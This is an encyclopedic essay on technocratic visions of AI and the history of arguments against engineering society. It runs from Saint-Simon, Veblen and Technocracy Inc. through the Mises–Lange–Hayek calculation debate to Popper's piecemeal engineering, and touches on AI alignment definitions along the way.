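# Technocratic visions of AI and the criticism of treating social change as engineering

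## What it means to treat social change as an engineering project

Technocratic visions of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a future in which people can design a better society and then build it, using machine intelligence that earlier designers lacked. The hope that experts could build a good society goes back at least to the early nineteenth century. Supporters and critics have disagreed ever since about how far changing a society resembles building a bridge.

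Suppose a town wants a bridge to carry lorries across a river. Nearly everyone agrees on the purpose. The engineers know the weight of the lorries, the force of the wind and the strength of steel, and publishing the drawings does not change how the steel behaves. When the bridge is finished, they load the deck, measure how far it sags and compare the result with their calculation.

Now suppose the same town wants to reform its schools. Some parents want better exam results, others want happier children, employers want recruits who can do arithmetic, and a few people mainly want lower taxes. People also react to whatever the council decides. Teachers drill pupils for whichever test the council uses to judge teaching, and parents who dislike the new catchment areas move house. Ten years later the council will have plenty of figures, but people will still disagree about whether the reform worked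 because they disagree about what schools are for.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called the problems that science developed to deal with "tame" and the problems of social policy "wicked". They argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail because nobody can give a definitive description of a wicked problem, and a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good against which to check an answer.

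Bridges and schools both involve politics and engineering. Somebody loses a house to a bridge's approach road, and a toll affects who can afford to cross. A school needs a timetable without clashes and a roof that keeps the rain out. People generally agree that engineers have a place in social reform, but they disagree about how much of a reform is a technical problem, like the timetable, and how much is a dispute about goals, such as what schools are for.

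### The main terms

Technocracy is rule, or the claim to rule, based on technical expertise rather than election, custom or property. In its strongest form, experts decide everything. In milder forms, such as central banks and public-health agencies, elected politicians choose the goals and experts choose the means.

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, as distinct from the ability to decide well. The underlying question, as Bagg and Knight put it in *Legitimacy* (2014), is why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two uses of the word. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate if its people believed in its authority. Most philosophers set a stricter condition, that the regime actually has the right it claims. A gang that controls a street may have effective authority there, and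 the residents may even accept it, without the gang having any right to give orders.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016) also gave a more detailed test in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, all the scientific work behind a new technology that set off such a transition, or if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at roughly the cost of employing people. Surveillance or autonomous weapons might also qualify if they became advanced enough to drive a change on that scale. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and suspected that this was partly because talk of a "fourth industrial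 revolution" was already widespread.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, which is close to the definition Karnofsky quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Transformative" AI is defined by its effect rather than its level of ability. A system that made mass surveillance very cheap might transform politics even if it were no good at anything else.

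Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend, though researchers use the word inconsistently. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a system is aligned in the plainest sense if it does what people want it to do, but researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, defines alignment to cover intended behaviour, goals and values. Its glossary also includes a distinction from systems engineering between verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation checks that the specification and the product meet the needs of the user, the developer or society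 ("did I build the right system?"). Validation is easy for a bridge but harder for a social change, because people disagree about what society needs, as they do about schools.

### Optimism, expert rule and the final state

Being hopeful about technology, having a picture of an ideal society (a utopia), and wanting engineers to run that society are separate views, though people often talk as if anyone who holds the first must hold the other two.

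Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, was very optimistic that new tools would, on the whole, make life better. Yet Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the end of his 1999 book *Weaving the Web*, where he writes, "We don't expect the system to eventually become perfect." The article criticises him for innocence about human conflict, which seems fair given what the web became. But he was not working from a blueprint, since he had a direction in mind but no fixed end state.

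Rule by experts does not require optimism. A safety regulator may want wide powers because she expects a new technology to do harm, and a central banker can set interest rates without any view of the ideal society.

Another belief is that society has a final state that somebody could design. This belief does not require machines, since the founder of a religious order may think that a rule of life is enough. Chandler and Veeraraghavan, in *Messy Utopias*, find it in technological utopias, which in their view appeal to people who want "a singular, completely legible future" and who treat unpredictability as a flaw to fix. They defend a "messy" kind of utopia, full of friction and in constant need of repair, so someone who uses the word "utopia" may not believe in a finished design.

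Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt. Anyone who wants to engineer society has to believe nearly the opposite, that somebody can direct how it changes. Technology and Society finds determinism in an October 2025 video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders, who, on the article's reading, treats AI as a force arriving from outside society.

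### The argument and its five assumptions

The engineering view of social change is that people can specify, build and deliver a better society as they do a bridge or a computer program. The argument for it has five steps, each an assumption, which are roughly these: we can say what a good society looks like (aims); we can collect the facts we need to get there (knowledge); we can foresee what our measures will do, or correct them as we go (prediction); all that is missing is enough intelligence or the right technique (bottleneck); so the people who can supply it may go ahead (authority).

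The *aims* assumption is that someone can specify the good state of society in advance. A couple can specify the kitchen they want before it is built, but few couples could specify their marriage in the same detail, and those who tried would probably want to revise the specification within a year.

The *knowledge* assumption is that one office or machine can gather all the information needed to reach that state. Managers at a bus company's headquarters have the passenger counts for every stop, but they may not know that the 8.10 runs late because the driver waits for a man with a walking frame. The driver may never have thought it worth reporting.

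*Prediction* in the strong sense means foreseeing the effects of a plan, while in the weak sense it only means observing them and correcting mistakes in time. Someone adjusting a shower needs only the weak kind, because the temperature changes within seconds and a mistake does little harm. A town that widens a road to clear a traffic jam needs more foresight. The extra lanes may attract extra drivers, but this may take years to show, and by then the houses along the old road will be gone. The philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between remaking a whole society from a blueprint and reforming it piece by piece is based largely on whether planners can notice and correct their mistakes in time.

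The *bottleneck* assumption is that intelligence or technique is in short supply, rather than agreement or power. Four flatmates with a filthy kitchen might install an app that draws up a perfect cleaning rota. The app will help a great deal if they all want a clean kitchen but keep forgetting whose turn it is. But the kitchen will stay filthy if one of them does not mind the dirt and the others cannot afford the rent without him.

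The last assumption, *authority*, is that those able to build the better society may decide to build it. A plumber knows better than a homeowner where the pipes can go, but that doesn't entitle him to turn her spare bedroom into a bathroom without her permission, even if the house would be better for it.

### What AI adds to each assumption

Many traditional objections to planning concern the limits of human planners, who read slowly, can hold only a few facts in mind at once, and get tired. An AI system that learned people's aims, gathered their knowledge and planned faster than any ministry might not have those limits, so objections that were good against human planners need to be tested again for AI.

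In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that AI could remove the need to specify a good society in advance by learning what people want from what they do. He divides the difficulty into three problems. The normative problem is choosing a target when people's values differ and conflict. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want, because their behaviour is incomplete evidence (a flatmate who never cleans might still prefer a clean kitchen). The dynamic problem is that the target changes over time, and AI may be one of the causes. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the possibility that a widely used system changes the values by which people later judge it. A planner who could change what people want in this way would find it easier to satisfy them.

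Großmann also reports a reply from Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that people's values differ and propose to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values but thinks it moves the problem to defining a fair process. He is right, but the move still helps, because societies have long experience of arguing about fair procedures, and a procedure can stay open to revision. The reply does give up the strong form of the aims assumption, since nobody specifies the good state any more and people instead keep making decisions that AI helps to carry out.

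AI probably strengthens the knowledge assumption most. A system that read every driver's messages and every passenger's complaint, and could ask drivers questions, might well learn about the man with the walking frame. But some missing facts do not exist yet, so no system could collect them. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes dangerous.

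Some hope that AI could make social measures easier to correct, by simulating a measure beforehand, watching its effects daily and adjusting at once. This is quite believable for small measures, but less so for large ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI, judged all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed that the core of the idea is "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity is one of their examples, because removing it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. If they are right, then the more transformative an AI-driven change is, the less planners can rely on correcting it afterwards, and the more they need to predict its effects accurately in advance.

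As with the school reform, it is also unclear when to assess the results. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI system in 2000 invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. People at the time might reasonably have concluded that the system had done what they intended. If Transformers caused severe harm decades later, anyone judging by consequences alone would have to reverse that verdict.

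Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expressed the bottleneck assumption in a famous motto: "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else." *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) quotes the motto and objects that it treats intelligence as one thing and as a well-formed problem. A simpler objection starts from the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. More of that ability does not determine which goals people should have, or make the stronger party give way. A defender of the motto could reasonably reply that some disagreements last only because nobody has found the bargain that would suit both sides, and that a very capable mediator might find it. To that extent, disagreement is partly a technical problem, and how large a part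 is an empirical question.

The best case for the authority assumption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his "normal justification thesis" is that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. For example, a patient does better to take the dose on the label than to calculate his own. If an AI system judged better than people in most areas of life, Raz's test would seem to favour obeying it in those areas, although he accepts that there are limits to what even a legitimate authority may order.

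Philip Pettit takes the opposing view. He holds that a state is just if it imposes an order that keeps its citizens free from domination, but legitimate only if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a perfectly just order can still be illegitimate. John Rawls, by contrast, held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. The relevant disagreement here is over whether the way a decision is made matters in itself or only through its results. Better machines cannot settle that disagreement, because they improve only the results.

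Engineers can also gain authority without anyone arguing that they should have it. Siddarth and colleagues describe the concentration of capital and decision-making in a small group of engineers as a practical consequence of the race for autonomous machine intelligence, not its original goal.

### Holding some of the five and not others

The full argument depends on all five assumptions, but people can accept some and reject others. Someone who accepts the first four but rejects the assumption about authority wants AI to advise elected governments. Someone who rejects only the bottleneck assumption may think the plans are excellent but expect powerful people to block them. Someone who accepts only the weak form of the prediction assumption will want small reforms that can be reversed.

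A single phrase is poor evidence that someone holds all of these assumptions. Hassabis's motto supports the bottleneck assumption but leaves open who should decide what "everything else" includes. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, as calling for a stop to AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem. He reasonably objects that this treats alignment as an engineer would, as something to solve once and for all. But the institute proposes to stop building, and nothing in the quoted sentence suggests that it thinks anyone can design a society. The essays in which AI executives describe the world they hope to bring about also need to be checked for each assumption separately.

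## Plans for a society run by engineers, and Hayek's objection, 1819–1945

Most of the five assumptions are older than the computer. In 1819 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon asked readers of his periodical *L'Organisateur* to imagine two disasters. In the first, France loses its fifty best physicists, fifty best chemists, fifty best engineers and so on through the bankers, farmers and masons, about 3,000 people in all. He thought the country would become a body without a soul and need at least a generation to recover. In the second, France keeps all these people but loses the king's brother, the royal dukes, ministers, bishops, judges and the ten thousand richest landowners, about 30,000 people. He thought the French would be sorry, because they are kind, but the state would not suffer, since plenty of others could do those jobs. The authorities prosecuted him for this, but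 a jury acquitted him.

He also drew up a constitution with three chambers. The first, mostly engineers with some artists, would propose public works. The second, made up of scientists, would examine the proposals. The third, made up of leading *industriels* (his word for everyone who produces, from farmers to bankers), would carry them out and control the money. Friedrich Engels later wrote the best-known statement of the hope behind this plan, that the government of persons would give way to the administration of things.

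The parable is a good illustration of who would be hard to replace, but a much weaker argument about who should rule. A town would be worse off losing its surgeons than its councillors. That doesn't mean the surgeons know whether the town should spend its money on a hospital or a school.

The American journalist Edward Bellamy turned a similar hope into a bestselling novel, *Looking Backward* (1888). A rich Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the big companies have merged peacefully into one, the nation itself. Everyone serves in an "industrial army" from the age of 21 to 45. The nation gives each citizen an equal yearly credit, recorded on a pasteboard "credit card", to spend at public stores. Citizens cannot transfer the credit, and what they don't spend normally goes back to the nation. Officers appoint the lower ranks and retired members choose the generals,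 so nobody votes for his own boss.

Bellamy noticed the problem of scarcity, which some later planners missed. When an article is scarce, his officials raise its price, temporarily or permanently, so that fewer people ask for it.

### Veblen's council of technicians

Bellamy's transition is so smooth that no particular group has to bring it about. In the last chapter of *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that engineers could do it. Technicians already ran the railways, mines and power stations, he argued, but they worked for businessmen, who limited output to the most profitable level. He claimed that if the technicians stopped work together, they could halt industry within weeks and then run it themselves.

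Veblen proposed a small central council of "resource engineers" and people who understood transport and distribution, with economists as consultants. It would share out power, materials and equipment among the main industries, avoid duplicated work and keep consumers supplied. It would also abolish "absentee ownership", meaning the ownership of industrial property by people who do not work with it. Veblen considered even capable businessmen "well-intentioned deaf-mute blind men" for the purposes of the new order, and he would have barred anyone trained in business from every responsible post because he thought they could only think in terms of profit.

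Veblen presented this as a demonstration that no revolution was coming, though it is easily read as a call for one. He wrote that the engineers were contented employees and that the public thought of them as cranks who needed a sensible businessman to watch them. Without the consent of the population and the active support of transport and industrial workers, a strike of technicians would produce only a spell of hardship. His irony makes it hard to tell how much he hoped to be wrong. Stabile (1987), in *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy*, adds that Veblen looked first to workers as the agents of change and later to engineers, each time in response to what that group was doing.

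Veblen's complaint about restricted output was reasonable, and much more machinery would stand idle within ten years. He said much less about how the council would know what to produce. He thought the technicians already knew the country's resources and the community's "habitual need and use" of goods. Habitual need gives a decent estimate of how much flour a city will want next month, but it doesn't reliably show whether people would give up some of their flour for a wireless set.

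### Technocracy Inc. and the energy certificate

Technocracy Inc. tried to turn this into a programme. Its leader was Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer, and its best scientist was M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist later famous for predicting the peak of American oil production. The movement's book *Introduction to Technocracy* (1933) documents a link to Veblen by including a note on his work. The fullest account of the programme is Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), a set of 22 lessons that starts with matter and thermodynamics and reaches society near the end. It carries no author's name, but a supporters' page attributes much of it to Hubbert. Supporters have put the lesson that describes the new society online, in the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010).

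The technocrats argued that wages no longer worked as a way to distribute goods. When production took a lot of labour, hourly pay gave workers roughly enough to buy what they had made. Machines had broken that connection, because output could now rise while hours fell. Factories therefore closed for lack of customers while people went without. The technocrats believed that no adjustment of money could fix this, and that North America needed an organisation to run the whole continent as one plant.

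The technocrats took as their model the engineering side of the Bell Telephone system, which had 300,000 staff. People who knew both the job and the candidate filled each post by appointment, not election, and a circuit designed without regard to Ohm's law failed no matter who had ordered it. The technocrats proposed to organise everything else the same way, in 50 to 100 "functional sequences" such as transport, textiles, education and public health. The heads of these sequences and a few others would form a Continental Control of about 100 people, who would choose a Continental Director from among themselves. He would serve until retirement unless two-thirds of them removed him. There would be no parties, parliament or juries. The technocrats would also redraw the map in blocks of one degree of latitude by one of longitude, putting New York in division 7340.

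The comparison works only because a telephone call, like a bridge, has an agreed purpose and an easy test of success, which the choice between houses and hospitals lacks. The technocrats largely avoided this problem by treating society's goal as fixed by the growth of technology. The *Study Course* states, "Whether we as individuals, may prefer that goal or some other is irrelevant." So the technocrats assumed that the aims were settled without ever quite defending that assumption.

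The technocrats planned to replace money with energy certificates. They objected to money because its value changes and because people can hoard it, steal it, bribe officials with it and use it to buy control of industry. They preferred energy because a gallon of petrol of a given grade always contains the same amount of it. An article's price would be the energy needed to make it.

Suppose the continent has ten adults, and the Continental Control decides that it can use 1,500 units of energy over the next two years. Roads, schools, hospitals and the upkeep of children take 500. The ten adults get 100 each from the other 1,000, whatever their job and whether or not they have retired. A bicycle takes 30 units to make and a pair of boots takes 4. Ana buys one bicycle and five pairs of boots, which leaves her with 50 units. She can't give them to her brother, and they expire at the end of the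 two years. If the ten adults have spent only 750 units by then, the fuel for the other 250 stays in the ground.

The technocrats chose a two-year period because some crops, such as Cuban sugar cane, took more than a year to grow. As an illustration, they used an income of 100,000 kilogram calories a day, roughly the energy in three gallons of petrol. That was enough to drive the Ford in their example nearly fifty miles. They expected most people to find it inconvenient to spend the whole amount. They also expected people to work for about twenty years, from age 25 to 45.

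Every purchase would also produce information. The clerk would punch the article and its energy cost into the certificate, which already showed the buyer's sex, district and job, and whether the buyer was working or retired. All cancelled certificates would go to one headquarters, where staff would tabulate them daily. The technocrats wrote that the result would be "exactly analogous to the control panel of a power plant". The plan is an unusually clear example of the knowledge assumption.

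But the panel would not show how much each person was willing to give up for a product. Suppose the factory can make three bicycles in the two years and six people want one. The price stays at 30 units because it is set by the energy cost, which only a change in the manufacturing process can alter. Headquarters can see that the bicycles have run out, but not that Ana would have given 60 units for one while her neighbour would have dropped out at 35, because nobody asks them. Bellamy's officials would at least have raised the price. The technocrats answered that a modern plant can make plenty of bicycles, which was reasonable in 1934, when factories everywhere were half empty. That answer is much less convincing for a flat overlooking the sea or an hour of the best surgeon's time, because energy is not what makes them scarce.

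The movement was most prominent in the winter of 1932–33. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed, banks were failing, and the group had charts, a connection to Columbia University and an explanation of why people could go hungry while warehouses were full. Newspapers wrote about it constantly for a few months. Then reporters found that Scott had exaggerated his engineering career, Columbia ended the connection, and Scott gave a poor speech on national radio in January 1933. When Franklin Roosevelt took office in March, people who wanted the government to act against the Depression could see it doing so.

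The technocrats also had no plan for getting into power. The *Study Course* says the change from a membership club to the administration of a continent "occurs spontaneously" as the organisation grows. Veblen had been more realistic in thinking that the engineers would need years of preparation and the consent of nearly everybody.

The organisation itself lasted much longer than the craze. Technocracy Inc.'s *The Energy Certificate* (1938), a pamphlet, went through seven printings by October 1945.

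### Do today's technology leaders descend from it?

The historian Jill Lepore thinks this movement influenced Silicon Valley. In an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges about *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), her book on rule by machines, she calls Elon Musk's political and economic ideas "incredibly outdated and old" and traces them to the technocrats of the 1930s.

Part of Lepore's evidence is that Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, became national chairman of the movement in Canada after losing his Saskatchewan farm in the Depression. By her account, the Canadian government later outlawed the movement and briefly jailed him. He went on to lead the Social Credit Party, which she describes as antisemitic, and moved his family to South Africa in 1950, two years after that country announced its policy of apartheid.

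The family connection is striking, but it doesn't show on its own that Haldeman influenced Musk, who was two when his grandfather died in 1974. Haldeman might have influenced him through family stories, and a historian could look for evidence of that in what Musk has said or read.

Lepore points instead to the boyhood reading of the other men she names, including Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos. They loved classic science fiction, but in her view they misread it, taking as instructions the stories H. G. Wells meant as arguments against empire. She may well be right, but a shared taste for Asimov and Heinlein is not the same as descent from Technocracy Inc. Lepore herself says that government by machine mostly came about by accident, and that a few company heads have pursued it on purpose only in this century.

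The technocrats promised abundance with little work, an income for everyone regardless of their job, and decisions by people who understand machines. These do resemble the promises Lepore hears now, but the differences are at least as large. Scott's movement wanted to abolish money, profit and differences in income. Veblen would have kept anyone with experience of running a large business out of every responsible post, which would rule out everyone on Lepore's list. The confidence that technical people should be in charge seems to have survived without the original hostility to private owners. Only Musk has a documented family tie to the movement, so it is better to claim no more than a resemblance for the others unless further evidence is found.

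### Could planners calculate without prices?

While engineers were designing societies without money, economists were arguing about whether such a society could work. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises first conceded that people would still trade goods with one another even if the state owned every factory and gave everyone equal bundles of coupons. If they traded one cigar for five cigarettes, the state would learn something about what cigars were worth, and it would cheat the cigarette smokers if it counted a cigar as only three cigarettes.

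The state owns all the lathes and locomotives, however, so nobody trades them and they have no prices. Without those prices, planners can't add up what anything costs. An official who needs a water main, for example, might be able to use either ten tonnes of copper or thirty tonnes of steel. Engineers can tell her that both will carry the water, but not which choice would leave the rest of the country better off, because that depends on what else people could do with the copper and steel. Under private ownership, she could multiply each metal's price by the tonnage and compare the costs.

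An energy account would give her an answer, though not necessarily a good one. Copper might take less energy in total and still be the wrong choice if the telephone engineers badly need it and nobody has much need for the steel.

In reply, supporters of planning could cite Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, who had shown before the First World War that simultaneous equations could describe a socialist economy and that the solution would contain a price for everything. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins answered in the 1930s that this did not help in practice, since nobody could solve thousands of equations at once.

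The Polish economist Oskar Lange then found a way to avoid solving them. In 1936 and 1937, according to his Econlib biography, he proposed a "market socialism" in which the government owns the major industries and a central planning board sets their prices. Households shop as usual. Factory managers must keep costs as low as they can and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board starts with any prices it likes, then raises a price when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus.

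Suppose the board sets the price of steel at 10 crowns a tonne. Factories order 120 tonnes, but at that price the mills find it worth making only 60. To close the shortage of 60, the board raises the price to 16. Some factories now switch to timber or postpone projects, so orders fall to 72, while the mills restart older furnaces and make 84. That leaves a surplus of 12, so the board lowers the price to 15, at which factories order 80 tonnes and mills make 80. The board has found the right price in two corrections without needing to know what anyone wanted the steel for.

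Lange playfully suggested that the future planning board put up a statue of Mises in its great hall, to thank him for making socialists think about prices. He was also conceding a point to Mises, because the board works only by imitating a market.

The introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay summarises several objections that Hayek raised in 1940. A manager with no stake in the result would have little reason to look hard for the cheapest method. An inspector could tell whether he had done so only by working out what the factory could have achieved under better management, and doing this for every factory would need an enormous bureaucracy. These are good objections, but they are mostly about motives, and Hayek made a deeper one in 1945.

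### Knowledge that nobody can send to headquarters

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the facts about resources and what people want. He agreed with the mathematicians that if one mind did, working out the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But the facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory bits in the heads of many people, and the real problem is how to use them.

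Hayek admitted that a committee of experts may well be the best place to keep scientific knowledge. But he was concerned with more ordinary knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns his living by filling half-empty cargo steamers, an estate agent knows which house is about to become free, and someone else knows when a machine stands idle. Hayek complained that people look down on this knowledge, as if profiting from it were slightly dishonest. He thought society gains as much from filling a ship as from improving its engine.

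He gave several reasons why this knowledge does not reach a planner. To put it into statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the differences may be just what matters for the decision. It also goes out of date. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that even a large factory keeps going through small daily adjustments, as when one supplier fails and another steps in at once. And people can often use what they know only if they are free to act on it, or at least willing to cooperate. Later readers often describe this knowledge as "tacit", meaning that people cannot put it into words. Hayek did not use the term in 1945, though he did note how much people rely on habits and rules whose meaning they don't understand. (The political scientist James C. Scott later made a related argument about local knowledge and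 the state.)

So decisions have to stay with what Hayek called the "man on the spot". But that man knows only his own circumstances, and he needs some way to coordinate his decisions with everyone else's. Hayek's answer was the price. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. A can manufacturer on another continent then uses less tin or tries a substitute, without knowing or needing to know why the price rose. The price of the substitute rises too, and other manufacturers who use it adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though hardly any of them know why it became scarcer.

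Hayek compared producers watching prices to engineers watching the hands of a few dials. The technocrats' control panel was a similar image, but they wanted a few people in one room to read every dial. Hayek's picture has no central control room, and everyone reads the two or three dials that matter to them.

Hayek's objection explains the flaw in the energy certificate better than Mises's argument does. The certificates would record in great detail what people had bought, but not what they had nearly bought, what they would do if fuel ran short, or what a mechanic in Cleveland had just noticed about his machine.

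Lange's board does better, because it uses shortages as signals and so does not need to know everything. But it has to set one price for "steel", when there are thousands of kinds of steel in thousands of places, and it changes that price only after the figures come in. A merchant who hears that a mill has caught fire can raise his price the same day.

Hayek's argument has limits, some of which he admitted. He wrote that prices work less well when they are slow to move, and he claimed only that nobody had designed an alternative that kept their advantages, not that their results were perfect. He also did not explain why a quarter of American workers were unemployed in the 1930s even though prices were public. And because a river has no price, a factory that poisons one gets no price signal to stop. His argument is strong against planning a whole economy centrally but much weaker against a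 tax, a safety rule or public spending in a slump.

In the 1945 essay, Hayek argued that intelligent people kept making this mistake because they wrongly applied to society the habits of thought they had developed in dealing with nature. Skidelsky's *The Machine Age* (2023) quotes a similar warning from Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* against uncritically using "the habits of thought of the natural scientist and the engineer". In essays from the early 1940s, which later became *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, Hayek traced these habits to Saint-Simon and the engineering schools of Paris. An engineer building a bridge receives the purpose from someone else, takes the prices of materials as given, and controls everything on the site. Hayek thought that a person used to this would mistake an economy, where thousands of people pursue their own purposes, for a badly run site.

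Hayek's diagnosis of planners does not show that any particular plan is wrong. Lange was an economist, and the shippers Hayek admired could be as methodical as any engineer. Even Skidelsky, who criticizes the engineering outlook, points out that the ambition to make society as efficient as a factory built the modern world. Still, Hayek identified a real difference between the two kinds of work. His point is separate from the objection Karl Popper published in the same year, which was about whether planners can learn from their mistakes.

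### What faster computers answer

By the 1960s computers could solve large sets of equations, and Lange thought this answered Hayek and Robbins. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that his reply to them would now be "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He now saw the market as an old computing device, and not a very good one, because it was slow, overshot and might never settle. Each adjustment towards a better price also made some people lose money and others gain.

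He did not want computers to replace the market completely. He admitted that some economic processes were too complicated for any computer. Shops also already sold consumer goods through a market that worked, so real customers would still have to confirm a computed forecast. He most wanted to use computers for long-term investment, because a planner can learn little from today's prices about a country's future economy. Nobody wanted television sets, for example, before there was a television industry. A planner could choose a goal, such as the fastest growth of national income, and use a computer to work out the future prices that fit it.

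Lange was right about the arithmetic, or at least he is now. In a foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev repeats his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that even planners with computers would need 30,000 years to work out one year's plan completely and consistently. The Soviet state was then setting 22 million prices. But suppose a country makes ten million products and each needs a hundred others as direct inputs. The table of inputs would contain a billion numbers, and a present-day laptop can do a billion multiplications in about a second. A few dozen passes through the table would give a fair estimate of how much of everything the country must make to deliver a given list of finished goods. Choosing the best list, when each product can be made by many methods, is much harder, but computers can still find good approximate answers.

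So Hayek and Robbins's argument of the 1930s, that nobody could do the calculations, has lost most of its force. Hayek's 1945 argument was instead about where the billion numbers come from, which Lange barely addresses in his 1967 essay.

Hayek assumed that knowledge would reach the centre as statistics, but a language model can work from ordinary messages, as with the bus drivers, and keep most of the detail. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI may shift decisions towards the centre because it can turn local know-how into something an organisation can record and move around. Big companies already run warehouses and delivery fleets from central systems that update by the minute. Hayek's objection is clearly weaker than it was in 1945 for knowledge that somebody already has and doesn't mind sharing.

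Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela disagree in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023). They argue that the prices planners need arise from people buying and selling things they own. Without that exchange there are no prices to collect, so in their view the problem was never one of computing power.

They are probably right about much of the knowledge. But a baker who wonders whether his street would buy a rye loaf at twice the usual price can't find out by asking his customers, who don't know either because they have never had to choose. Somebody has to bake the loaf and risk not selling it. An AI system could suggest the experiment and perhaps predict the result well, and a planner could let thousands of bakers run their own experiments. But the planner would then have partly returned to what Hayek recommended, since the bakers would be deciding for themselves. An AI that had to approve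 each loaf in advance would reject some that would have sold, because they looked foolish on the existing data.

Planners also need factory managers to report honestly. A manager who could make 100 tractors may report that he can make 80, so that next year's target is easy. Sensors on the production line would help to catch him, but they would also give him a reason to run the line slowly while it is monitored. More computing power at headquarters would not change his incentive. Sellers in a market lie too, but a seller who understates what he can produce loses sales.

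People outside the central planning office will have AI too, so it is unfair to compare a planner with AI to a market without it. If every baker and shipper has a system that revises his plans by the hour, the planner will have more changes to keep up with.

Someone would still have to choose a goal for Lange's computer. He suggested the growth of national income, which uses prices to add up different goods, such as loaves and bicycles. Those prices would exist because his plan kept a market for consumer goods. Even with perfect data, someone has to decide how much growth to give up for a shorter working week or a clean river. Hayek described the economy as serving people's ends, "whose relative importance only these individuals know".

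## Philosophical objections to designing a society, 1945–1968

Hayek wrote mainly about economies. Between 1945 and 1968, Karl Popper, Michael Oakeshott, Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas objected to designing a whole society, though they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Popper was a liberal who admired engineers, and Oakeshott was a conservative who distrusted the comparison between engineering and politics. Habermas came from the Marxist tradition, and Arendt did not belong to any political camp.

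### Popper: planners must be able to notice their mistakes

Popper wrote his two books on the subject while teaching in New Zealand in the late 1930s and early 1940s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he called them his "war effort". Bailly, in *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*, quotes his favourable description of the social engineer, who asks no questions about "historical tendencies or the destiny of man" and concentrates on changing things. Popper even thought Marx had done too little engineering. According to *The Politics of Democracy*, his complaint was that Marx expected history to produce the new society's institutions and so discouraged research into how to build them.

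In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper distinguished two kinds of social engineer. The utopian engineer draws up a blueprint of the whole society in its final state and then works out the steps towards it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst and most urgent evils and fights them one at a time. Popper's examples of piecemeal work include health insurance, arbitration courts and budgets that counter a depression. According to Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy*, a piecemeal engineer may have ideals about the general welfare, but he does not try to reach them by redesigning society as a whole. He can even rewrite a constitution if he expects surprises and can respond to them.

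One of Popper's arguments against the blueprint is that anyone who rebuilds a whole society at once gives up the chance to learn from it. People learn from a mistake only by connecting the result with its cause, he argued, and they cannot do this when everything changes together. Suppose a government nationalises the bakeries, cuts the working week to thirty hours and moves half a million people to new towns, all in one year, and by the next winter bread is short. The new bakery managers may be bad at their jobs, the bakers may be working too few hours, or the lorries may be moving furniture to the new towns instead of delivering bread. The government cannot tell, so it does not know which measure to change. This counts against even the weak form of the prediction assumption, on which planners only need to correct their measures as they go.

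Making many changes at once may be less of an obstacle to separating their effects than Popper thought. Since the 1920s, farm scientists had varied seed, fertiliser and watering in a single trial and still separated the effects. They could do this because they had dozens of plots to compare, while a government reforming a whole country has only one case.

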